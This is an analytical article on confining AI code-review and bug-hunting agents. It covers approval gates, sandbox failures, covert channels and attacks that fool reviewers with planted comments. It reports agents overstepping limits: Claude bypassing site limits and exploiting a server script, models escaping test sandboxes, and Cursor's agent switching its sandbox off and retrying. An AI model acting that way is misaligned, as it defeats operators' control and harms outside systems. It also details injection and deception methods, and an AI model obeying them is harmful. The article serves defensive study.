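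The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security settings and bypassing review. One rule covers running code copied from outside repositories, which a bug-proving tool does, so the classifier has to decide whether the user's request authorized it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

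*Ajar* (2026), which measures how much authority agent defences leave open, shows how heavily the classifier relies on apparent consent. The researchers instructed Claude Code to make particular tool calls and recorded auto mode's decisions. Auto mode allowed only some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, but allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's message. This is reasonable if the user meant it, but it doesn't protect someone who has pasted in an attacker's text, as the employee did in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Anthropic has since created a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request.

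A subagent receives its task where a user's message would normally be, so anything the main agent delegates looks authorized. Auto mode checks the task when it is delegated, while the user's real request is still visible. It checks the subagent's actions again when the results come back, in case something the subagent read has steered it. This second check is important for a harness that runs many bug-hunting subagents at once, but it only attaches a warning to the results.

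After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user. On a build server there is no user to ask, so Claude Code stops the job.

Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. Since version 2.1.283 it has been the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's settings file cannot switch it on, so a hostile repository cannot use that file to replace a user's manual approvals with the classifier.

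### Codex's auto-review

Codex runs commands without review if they stay within the sandbox's limits. When a command needs to go further, for example to reach a blocked website, Codex asks for approval. With auto-review, that request goes to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox's limits stay the same.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer checked the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three.

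The reviewer gets more information than auto mode's classifier. It receives tool output and the agent's messages to the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. It could therefore look up who owns a computing job before letting the agent cancel it. But text planted in a file can reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions caused by injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for injections fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though OpenAI considers most of the extra misses minor. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. That shows it rarely blocks actions users would allow, but it is weak evidence of safety, because users approve nearly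 everything. OpenAI found ways to mislead the reviewer in its attack testing, and Trębacz and colleagues write that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

### How often auto mode is wrong

According to Anthropic's March figures, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% (nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached. If a bug hunt made 1,000 calls that resembled ordinary coding, about four would be wrongly blocked. The true number is probably higher because security work looks more like an attack.

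Nine out of 52 is a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of true rates consistent with such a count, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, this gives 19.6% plus or minus 10.2 points, or roughly 9% to 30%. The same formula puts the data-theft figure between about 4% and 7%. The interval covers only the luck of the draw. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so any dangerous action that nobody noticed is missing.

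*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent test of auto mode. It used 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old files or cancelling stale jobs, that varied in how precisely they named their targets. The simulated systems contained things the user owned alongside very similar things that belonged to someone else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 authorized actions.

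Much of the result comes from file edits. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder. When Claude could not find the usual command for cancelling a job, it often edited the record instead, and the harness allowed the edit without consulting the classifier. All 51 unauthorized file edits got through this way. Even among the 91 unauthorized actions it did examine, the classifier missed 64 (70%).

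The setup exaggerates the file-edit problem, since real systems usually have working commands and often keep their records elsewhere. Each request also ran only once, and a language model judged most of the actions, though it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 actions the researchers checked. But the gap is real. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares approval systems for coding agents, found that file operations inside the working folder still skipped the classifier in an October version of Claude Code.

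The three miss rates for auto mode describe different kinds of danger:

| Miss rate | Dangerous actions tested | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (Anthropic, March) | 52 | Claude overreaching in real work at Anthropic |
| 81% (Ji and colleagues, April) | 142 | Claude handling vague requests where permitted and forbidden targets looked alike, including file edits that skip the classifier |
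| 11% (Anthropic, August) | 1,053 | Obviously dangerous commands inserted into testers' prompts |

A classifier can refuse an obviously dangerous command with little information about the user. To block the wrong cancellation in Ji and colleagues' test, it would have needed information about who owned each job, and auto mode's classifier does not receive the output containing it. The miss rate therefore depends mostly on how many cases of each kind a test contains, so the drop from 17% to 11% does not show that the classifier improved.

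Better evidence of improvement comes from tests that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the successful attacks, and Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier's overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

None of the three figures estimates how often auto mode would stop the author of a hostile library. Ji and colleagues left prompt injection out of their test, and the other two figures come from data that included no library written to deceive a reviewer.

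### Injection tests and a targeted attack

Anthropic tested injection attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and none succeeded with auto mode on. With neither auto mode nor the injection detectors, the same attacks succeeded in 3.7% of attempts, according to the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in July 2026.

The system card's coding test is closer to a code review. An automated attacker, which Gray Swan had tuned on earlier models, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5, but at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Adding the detectors that scan tool output cut these figures to 0.18% and four scenarios. This test did not include auto mode's classifier. In a separate Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding on the first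 attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen.

For its August announcement, Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with auto-review. The company ran 72 browser-based injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. With the approval gates off, the rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude result therefore mostly measures the models' own resistance, as the gate had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review had a much more visible effect, cutting successful attacks by about two thirds. OpenAI released a new version of it after the test.

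As with the 129 browser scenarios, a score of zero does not mean the true rate is zero, and the system card warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". In August 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported that a targeted attack on this combination of model and gate succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of trials.

Both results can be correct. Trajectory Labs measured how well auto mode stopped attacks optimized against an older model, Opus 4.7. An attacker targeting the current product needs only one approach that works. Fixed test sets are useful for comparing products or versions, but a score of zero does not mean that a determined attacker has no chance of succeeding.

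### What a gate adds to a sandbox

Approval gates are most useful for actions that the sandbox has to permit, such as posting to GitHub, which the Comment and Control attack used to leak credentials. A network allowlist can't distinguish an ordinary comment from one containing a key, but a classifier can at least some of the time. Before allowing a push, Anthropic's classifier now also checks whether the destination is public or private.

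Approval gates can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it to a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

A gate can also make a sandbox easier to use. OpenAI's argument for auto-review is that users who get tired of approving exceptions switch the sandbox off altogether.

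An approval gate, like other checks in the harness, cannot control what a command does once it is running. In OpenAI's illustration, 93% of actions never reached the reviewer, so their safety depended on how tight the sandbox's limits were. Claude Code's unchecked file edits also depend on the sandbox, or on someone reading the changes later. An operator who replaced the sandbox with a gate would be relying on the gate alone to limit both running commands and actions that no one reviews.

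Experienced users seem to treat auto mode as one safeguard among several. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that Anthropic chose to feature. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking each call by hand when working on production systems, and Gusto sends the agents' traffic to outside tools through a proxy with its own checks. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all coding work but approves every pull-request review that Claude writes before it goes out.

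An approval gate would add little in the disposable review environment described earlier. The tool has no network connection or secrets, and the operator has already decided that the library's code may run, so asking before each command would mainly give people more prompts to click through. Approval is worth requiring when the harness downloads packages or publishes a comment or fix. These actions are few, so a person can take time over each one. Even fresh reviewers missed many dangerous commands, and the text of a command often doesn't make its effects clear, so the person should also see what the action will change and where it will go.

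## Where sandboxes and tool limits fail

A sandbox protects its operator only while five assumptions hold. The limits must be in force before any untrusted code runs, and programs outside the sandbox must treat its output as untrusted. Approved connections must carry only what the operator intended, the isolation software must work as designed, and the tool must have no way around the limits when they block its task. In 2026, vendors and researchers reported failures of all five. Some were mistakes in one product that a patch could fix, but others would affect any sandbox that lets a tool do useful work.

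### Limits that start too late

Software that opens a project often reads the project's settings before it sets up its protections. If one of those settings can start a program, that program runs without a sandbox.

Google's Gemini CLI had this flaw on build servers until April 2026. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports in *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) that a malicious settings file could make its container launcher run an attacker's commands on the host before the sandbox started. The attacker needed no special privileges, and INCIBE lists the severity as 10.0, the maximum. A notice from the UAE's Cyber Security Council, published by Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, ADGM, recorded no known attacks using the flaw.

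According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), the advisory for the fix, the flaw arose because Gemini CLI automatically trusted every folder on a build server, including those that held strangers' pull requests. At a terminal, it asked the user whether to trust a folder. The fixed version loads a project's settings only if the operator has explicitly trusted the folder. This broke pipelines that relied on the old behaviour, and their owners had to review each one. The advisory tells operators who handle untrusted pull requests to harden their workflows and then switch on the same trust option that everyone else uses. An operator who switches it on to repair a broken pipeline without hardening the workflow brings back much of the original risk.

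Flaws disclosed in September 2026 affected far more products. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, reports that Manifold Security found eight of them in seven command-line coding agents. Git keeps some of a project's settings in a hidden folder, and a few of those settings can name a program for Git to run. The agents call Git when they start up, so a hostile folder could run a program outside the sandbox without asking the user. In Claude Code this happened before the user had accepted the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code before the user had logged in. OpenAI published three advisories about the same kind of flaw in Codex.

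After three earlier reports of project code running before the user had agreed to anything, Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait until the user accepts the prompt before reading a project's own settings. That change evidently did not cover the settings that Git itself reads. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026), which describes a related flaw in another coding tool, finds that developers of each agent tend to fix only the path that led to their own last incident. In that tool, a code comment identified the gap its developers had left open.

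GitLab recommends that tools override every such setting each time they call Git, or avoid the features that run outside programs, though some legitimate projects use those features. Cloning a repository over the usual connections does not copy these settings, so the risk comes mainly from projects that arrive as archives or shared folders.

Operators do not have to wait for vendors to find every path of this kind. If the harness creates a virtual machine before copying the project into it, a program that starts early still runs inside the virtual machine. The failure is therefore specific to certain products and does not make confinement ineffective. Avoiding it takes more work, because the operator has to build an environment around the whole agent instead of relying on the agent to start its own sandbox.

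### Outside programs that act on the sandbox's output

A sandboxed tool can stay within every limit and still cause harm if a program outside the sandbox later acts on something the tool wrote. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven such cases and related bypasses that the company Pillar Security found in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent did not have to break the sandbox. In one, an agent in Cursor changed a file inside the project, as its sandbox allowed, and an editor extension outside the sandbox later ran that file.

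Many programs on developers' machines do this. Editors load a project's task lists, Git extensions scan its folders, and other tools run its hooks. NVIDIA's rule against writing to an agent's own configuration files covers only some of these cases. Background services cause a similar problem. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach the service that manages containers on a developer's machine, which could act as another confused deputy by doing work for the agent that the sandbox would have refused.

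Five of the seven findings led to fixes. Google accepted the other two, both in Antigravity, as valid but lowered their rating because it judged them hard to exploit. For one, it reasoned that the victim would have to fall for a trick or trust a repository with hidden instructions. That makes sense for developers who work on their own code, but it is much less reassuring for security reviewers, who open such repositories as part of their job.

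Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program on the host. They also recommend running such helper programs under the same limits as the agent and recording which files the agent wrote. Pillar sells a product that monitors these handovers, so it benefits from stressing them, but the vendors' fixes confirm that most of the flaws were real. The approvals would add prompts for people who already approve nearly everything.

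A stronger sandbox does not solve this. Docker runs coding agents in micro-VMs, but by default they still edit the project folder on the host directly, according to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese account of Docker's guidance. An agent can therefore change Git hooks and build files that the developer later runs, and Git does not list an altered hook among the project's changes. Docker offers an option that gives the agent its own copy of the project. The developer must then bring back any changes worth keeping, which takes time but provides a chance to check them.

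People are likely to act on what AI security tools produce. A developer who doubts a finding may check it by running the tool's proof on a laptop, although a hostile library may have influenced what the tool wrote. A suggested fix can change a build script. The report itself may quote planted text, and another agent may read it. Anthropic came across this danger when staff shared the working prompt from its phishing exercise on internal chat. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read the chat, so the staff added a marker that would show whether any agent had picked up the prompt.

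The disposable review environment described earlier would have stopped the file-based escapes that Pillar found if people had also run every proof in a fresh sandbox. But even a flawless sandbox cannot control what people and programs do with the report, so part of this failure would remain.

### Approved connections that carry data out

Any connection that a sandbox permits can carry information its operator did not mean to release. Butler Lampson described this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), using the example of a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. An operating system can stop the program from writing files or sending messages, but the owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode some of the data in it. The program can also vary how heavily it uses the machine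 while another of the owner's programs measures the load. Lampson called this second route a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

A little arithmetic shows why no filter can close these routes completely. If a program can produce *N* outputs that the receiver can tell apart, then each output can carry up to

log₂ *N* bits.

An output with *N* possible values can carry up to log₂ *N* bits, which is zero only when *N* = 1 and the output is always the same. Suppose a review tool posts public comments that give each finding one of four severity levels and one of four confidence levels. The 16 combinations let each finding carry 4 bits, so 64 findings could encode a 256-bit key without any suspicious text. Stricter formats and limits on the number of comments slow the leak, but an output that depends on the program's work can always reveal something about the information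 available to the program.

An attacker can exploit the leak only if the program has access to a secret and the attacker can see the output, so the leak matters most in private projects where contractors can read the reviewer's comments.

The leak that Anthropic reported in 2026 was much cruder. Cowork, its desktop agent, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so the network allowlist permitted them. Someone outside the company showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated".

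Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as granting every function the listed site offers. It added a second proxy, inside Cowork's virtual machine, which passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries that machine's own session token. The proxy has to intercept the traffic, which gives Anthropic another custom component to maintain. A program that took full control of the virtual machine could presumably get past the proxy.

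This case matters for AI security tools because even a tightly confined reviewer usually needs a connection to its model. If an operator's proxy adds the model key, the operator can apply the same rule by having the proxy refuse any request that already carries a different key. Docker's sandboxes have a similar weakness, according to @IT. Code inside cannot copy the developer's login key but can use a program on the host to log in with it, so the network rules have to limit where those logins can go.

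Anthropic could fix its mistake of checking only the destination. Lampson's confinement problem has no such fix, because a tool that communicates nothing is useless. No product can therefore confine a tool perfectly, but an operator who keeps secrets out of the sandbox leaves the tool with little to leak.

### Flaws in the isolation software

An attacker can also break the sandbox by exploiting a bug in the software that enforces it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Kernels and virtualization software have always had such flaws, but AI security tools are built to find them.

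One kernel flaw can be enough for an attacker to escape a container, because containers share the host's kernel. It is not enough to escape a virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

Anthropic designed Cowork's virtual machine for an attacker who has already taken over the kernel inside it. Software outside that kernel enforces two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms, so those two would keep working even if the attacker had full control inside. The kernel itself enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal.

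Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that after the July incidents, the company moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger isolation. It also ran automated monitors over records of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking the boundary of its sandbox software. Models did exploit various configuration mistakes, but without compromising any outside system. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because an earlier scan of about 141,000 records overlooked a set that contained another incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

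Anthropic advises the companies that test its unreleased models to try to break their own sandboxes first. The model should examine the configuration for weaknesses and then attempt an escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. If it succeeds, it should stop and report. Such a test takes skilled people's time, and a failed attempt does not prove that the sandbox has no flaws.

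Another drawback of virtual machines is that security software on the host cannot see inside them. Companies that evaluated Cowork asked why their monitoring tools could not inspect it, and Anthropic could offer only activity logs that administrators retrieve afterwards.

Each isolation flaw defeats one implementation until someone patches it. Operators can never know they have patched the last one, so it helps to review hostile code on a separate machine that holds nothing else of value. An attacker who escapes then reaches a nearly empty machine, though the operator must pay for that machine and keep it off the company's internal network.

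### Tools that work around limits unprompted

A tool may work around a restriction to finish its task, even when no attacker has steered it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases. Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool, and it reached data that a site had put behind a fee or an access token. In the case that most resembles security work, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a scientific tool on a university's website, found a flaw in one of its scripts and used it to run commands on the server. The Tribune reported these details in *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

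Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and knew of no case involving customer data. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company still cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Some public tests moved offline and others ended. Anthropic also updated its web tools to detect and block such behaviour. The new checks stopped every case it had reported, but they may miss new ones.

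Training may be part of the cause. A model that earns rewards by cheating on its training tasks may learn to seek success by any available means. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In tests where another model simulated the computer systems, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other machines. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

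An agent can also make an attack worse on its own. Forever Security tested a hostile web page that led Cursor's agent to ask for permission to run a command, and the user approved with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command. Help Net Security reports that the agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026.

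Sometimes the limit does not exist. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents from security tests built by the same partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

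These models ran without the safeguards against misuse that Anthropic builds into its released products, so the incidents do not show how often an ordinary code reviewer would do the same. But bug hunting rewards the same persistence as those tests. Anthropic found that agents often look for other ways to complete a task when a target is offline or the task is impossible. A bug-hunting agent faces a similar obstacle when it has to prove a bug in a sandbox that lacks the database the bug depends on.

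Anthropic's advice to its testing partners would suit operators of AI security tools too:

- Check that the sandbox is sealed before every run.
- Confirm that the task is possible.
- Tell the model what it should not do, because a statement such as "you have no internet access" may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the run and stop it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

Each measure costs time, and a sealed sandbox rules out tasks that need live services.

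Such workarounds defeat instructions, checks inside individual tools and any sandbox the agent can switch off, but not a correctly configured boundary enforced from outside the agent.

### How Anthropic revised its designs

Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude is unusually open about what went wrong, and the changes did not all make confinement tighter.

| Earlier design | Problem | Revision | Effect on confinement |
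|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code asked before each write, command or network request | Users stopped reading the prompts | A sandbox from the operating system, with fewer prompts | Tighter |
| Claude Code read project settings before the trust prompt | Project code ran before the user agreed | Claude Code waits for the user's answer | Tighter |
| Cowork ran its agent loop inside the virtual machine | A start-up failure made the whole product unusable | The loop runs on the host, and code still runs inside | Slightly looser |
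| Cowork ran locally installed tool servers inside the virtual machine | They were hard to audit, broke when the machine updated and could not reach local databases | The servers run on the host | Looser |
| Cowork's proxy checked only where traffic was going | Files left through an approved site | A second proxy checks whose session each request belongs to | Tighter |

Moving the tool servers to the host made Cowork more reliable, but administrators now have to decide which servers to trust as they would any other installed program. An AI security reviewer that relied on one of these servers could send requests from inside its sandbox to a program running outside it.

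Across these products, Anthropic found that the virtualization software, gVisor and seccomp held up, while its own proxy and the code around the trust prompt failed. Established software has been attacked and repaired for years, unlike a new proxy. An operator who builds a review sandbox should therefore write as little custom code as possible and test that code hardest.

Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account but complained that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard for buyers to know how far to trust them. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking a vendor what the agent can write, which programs outside the sandbox act on those files, which background services the agent can reach and which commands skip approval.

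## False verdicts: the harm a sandbox does not stop

An attacker who wants people to install bad code may not need to defeat the sandbox. Suppose the archive library from the earlier example really does have an unchecked size field, and its author has falsely written in a comment beside it that another part of the library checks the size first. The hunter reads the comment and stops investigating the field. The review then reports no findings, even though the sandbox worked as designed and let out nothing but the report.

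The company then installs the library on its servers, where it runs with the servers' permissions and opens customers' files. Anyone who knows about the size field can send one of those servers a malformed archive. The damage happens wherever someone acts on the verdict, perhaps weeks later and on a machine where the tool never ran.

The verdict may determine whether a public project merges a pull request or whether a hosting service keeps a customer's script online. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) warn that projects that automatically merge AI-approved changes could endanger all the software that depends on them.

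The value of a clean verdict depends on how often the tool catches bad code. Let π be the share of bad libraries among those the company considers, *d* the chance that the tool flags a bad one, and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags a good one. Among the libraries that come back clean, the share of bad ones is

π(1 − *d*) ÷ (π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)).

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the libraries are bad and the tool wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. If it catches 90% of the bad ones, about one in 900 of the libraries it clears is bad. If misleading comments in the code cut the detection rate to 5%, about one in 95 is bad. That is slightly worse than the one in 100 the company would face with no review, and the company would believe it had checked the libraries.

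### Misleading evidence and injected commands

An injected command is an instruction to the tool, such as to run a program or send a file, whereas misleading evidence gives the tool a false reason to believe something about the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues make this distinction for their own attack, which skews the model's judgment without changing its instructions.

Defences against malicious instructions do little against false evidence, such as a comment that falsely states that a value has already been checked. A detector can look for instructions in the code, and a sandbox or an approval gate can block the actions they call for. But the false comment contains no instructions and requests no action, so these defences don't catch it. It also resembles the comments that honest programmers often write and good reviewers use.

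*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) measured how false evidence affects models' ability to detect vulnerabilities. The study took pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and gave models notes about them from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some of the notes were fabricated. False notes that a missing check existed lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and sometimes raised it because the model searched for the check and found it.

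The models could often have spotted the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked DeepSeek's chat model only to check each note against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During an ordinary review, it disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. They suggest that an alarm sends the model to the line in question, while an assurance gives it a reason to skip that line, but they acknowledge that the study does not prove this. The pattern favours attackers, who want to plant false assurances rather than false alarms.

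### Fixed comments and tailored comments

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether comments can fool an AI code reviewer. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found almost no effect. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, each with one known vulnerability, and showed them to eight models with and without misleading comments. The comments claimed, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. The change in detection ranged from a 4-point fall to a 5-point rise, depending on the model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. More elaborate deceptions, tried on 30 of the programs, did no better.

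Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found in *ALIBI* that code comments could defeat nearly every detection. Their attacker, a coding agent, wrote a function containing a null-pointer dereference, a flaw in which a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing and usually crashes. The agent submitted the function without comments and read the detector's explanation of why it was vulnerable. It then wrote comments denying the assumption behind that explanation, usually by citing something outside the file that the detector could not see. If the detector still reported the flaw, the agent revised the comments, for up to five rounds.

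For comparison, the researchers also tried one fixed comment that said only that the pointer was valid. The table shows how many of each detector's correct detections changed to "safe".

| Detector | Underlying model | Fixed comment | Tailored comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B | 12 of 114 (11%) | 112 of 115 (97%) |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B | 7 of 111 (6%) | 103 of 113 (91%) |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 115 (3%) | 106 of 111 (95%) |
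| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 17 of 98 (17%) | 105 of 105 (100%) |

Tailored comments also reversed 73% to 100% of detections of use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released.

The studies find similar results for fixed comments when detections are counted the same way. Wu and Nita-Rotaru count only the detections lost because of a comment, while Thornton reports losses minus gains. In Thornton's test, Llama 3.3 lost 12 of its 72 detections and gained 11 others, a net loss of one. Counting only losses gives 1% to 7% for Thornton's five commercial models and 14% to 23% for the three open-source ones, close to the 3% to 17% in the table. Much of this may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

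The disagreement is therefore about tailored comments, which Thornton deliberately left out. The studies also tested different models. Two of the detectors that Wu and Nita-Rotaru attacked run on small open models and the other two on OpenAI models from 2024, while Thornton's tests included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In *ALIBI*, tailoring clearly made the difference, because the same detectors mostly withstood the fixed comment. But the study did not test a current frontier model against an attacker who keeps adjusting the comment.

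Alexopoulos and colleagues come closest to filling that gap. They took 33 vulnerabilities that 20 real projects had fixed and wrote pull requests that undid the fixes. Claude Code, running on Anthropic's 4.5 models, and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, reviewed the requests. When the requests had bland descriptions, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33.

Stock phrases claiming authority or correctness did not help the attacker. In 264 tests, they led to one additional approval, which did not recur when the researchers repeated the review. Some claims aroused suspicion. In one case, Claude Code remarked that security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments.

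The researchers then had a language model write the description, read each rejection and revise. This got 32 of the 33 approved, including the four that had passed with a bland description. Each round cost less than $2. An attacker could do this on a private copy of the project and submit only the final version to the real one. The result shows that a frontier model from late 2025 could be persuaded this way. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, and the result does not show how much harder they are to persuade.

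Stronger models seem to resist manipulation better. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) falsely credited code changes to a respected author, forged a list of passed checks, and added a note that false alarms slow the team down. They did not adapt these details to any model. Five open models lost 75% to 97% of their correct detections, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 16%, GPT-5.2 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%. This measure counts lost detections but not gained ones, so part of Claude's 16% may be chance.

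Llama 3.3 was tested in both this study and Thornton's. Fixed comments lowered its detection rate by one percentage point in Thornton's test, while fixed metadata removed 97% of its detections here. Both tests used the same model and untailored text, so neither model strength nor tailoring can explain the gap. The forged details were different, and the code probably mattered as well. Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, with flaws that ordinary scanners could find. Shahriar and colleagues ran their attack on real C and C++ functions. In their other tests on the same collection, the models flagged repaired functions nearly as often as vulnerable ones, which means they were close to guessing and easy to sway.

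### Rechecking Cloudflare's "bypass zone"

Attackers already plant text in code to mislead AI reviewers. In March 2026, Cloudflare found a script on its hosting service with thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, claiming that the code was harmless. Cloudflare (2026) then inserted similar notices into 100 scripts that it had confirmed as malicious or abusive, and asked seven models for verdicts, making 18,400 calls in total.

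The models caught 67.3% of the scripts when there were no notices. When notices made up less than 1% of a file, which Cloudflare calls the "bypass zone", detection fell to 53.3%. When they made up more than half, detection rose to about 99%. According to Cloudflare, a few notices can sway the model, while a large number reveal the author's intent.

This comparison mixes scripts of different sizes. Twenty notices may fill a good part of a small script but are a tiny fraction of a large one. The group below 1% therefore contains disproportionately many large scripts, and the models struggled with those even without notices. Cloudflare also published detection rates by file size, which allow a fairer comparison. The last row of the table weights each size by its number of scripts.

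| Script size | Scripts | No notices | 1 notice | 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| Weighted average | 100 | 66.8% | 65.1% | 66.9% |

On average, one notice lowered the models' detection rate by less than 2 points, and 20 notices did not lower it. Most of the 14-point drop therefore probably reflects file size. File size alone would produce the 53.3% average in the group below 1% if scripts over 3 MB made up about 51% of that group, compared with 33% of the whole set. Cloudflare does not publish the mix of file sizes, so this is an inference. The 99% at the other end may also reflect file size, since notices can easily fill half of a small script and the models caught nearly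 all the small scripts anyway.

Individual models did react. With 20 notices, one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%, while another rose from 65% to 75%. Cloudflare's count of 18,400 calls is also odd, because testing 23 versions of each of 100 scripts takes that many calls only with eight models, not seven. The averages may include runs that are missing from its model-by-model results.

File size had a much larger effect than the notices. Even without notices, the models missed more than four fifths of the scripts over 3 MB, either because the file did not fit into the model's context window or because a few malicious lines were lost among thousands of lines of ordinary library code. An author can therefore get a false "safe" verdict by making the script large, without writing any false statements.

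### Which defences held up

Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried several defences against their own attack. The table gives the share of correct detections that the attacker still flipped. The attacker could revise its comments against every defence except the filter in the last row.

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 91% | 95% | 100% |
| Prompt warning not to trust comments | 94% | 94% | 42% | 99% |
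| The same warning, plus an order to analyse the code first | 91% | 93% | 49% | 100% |
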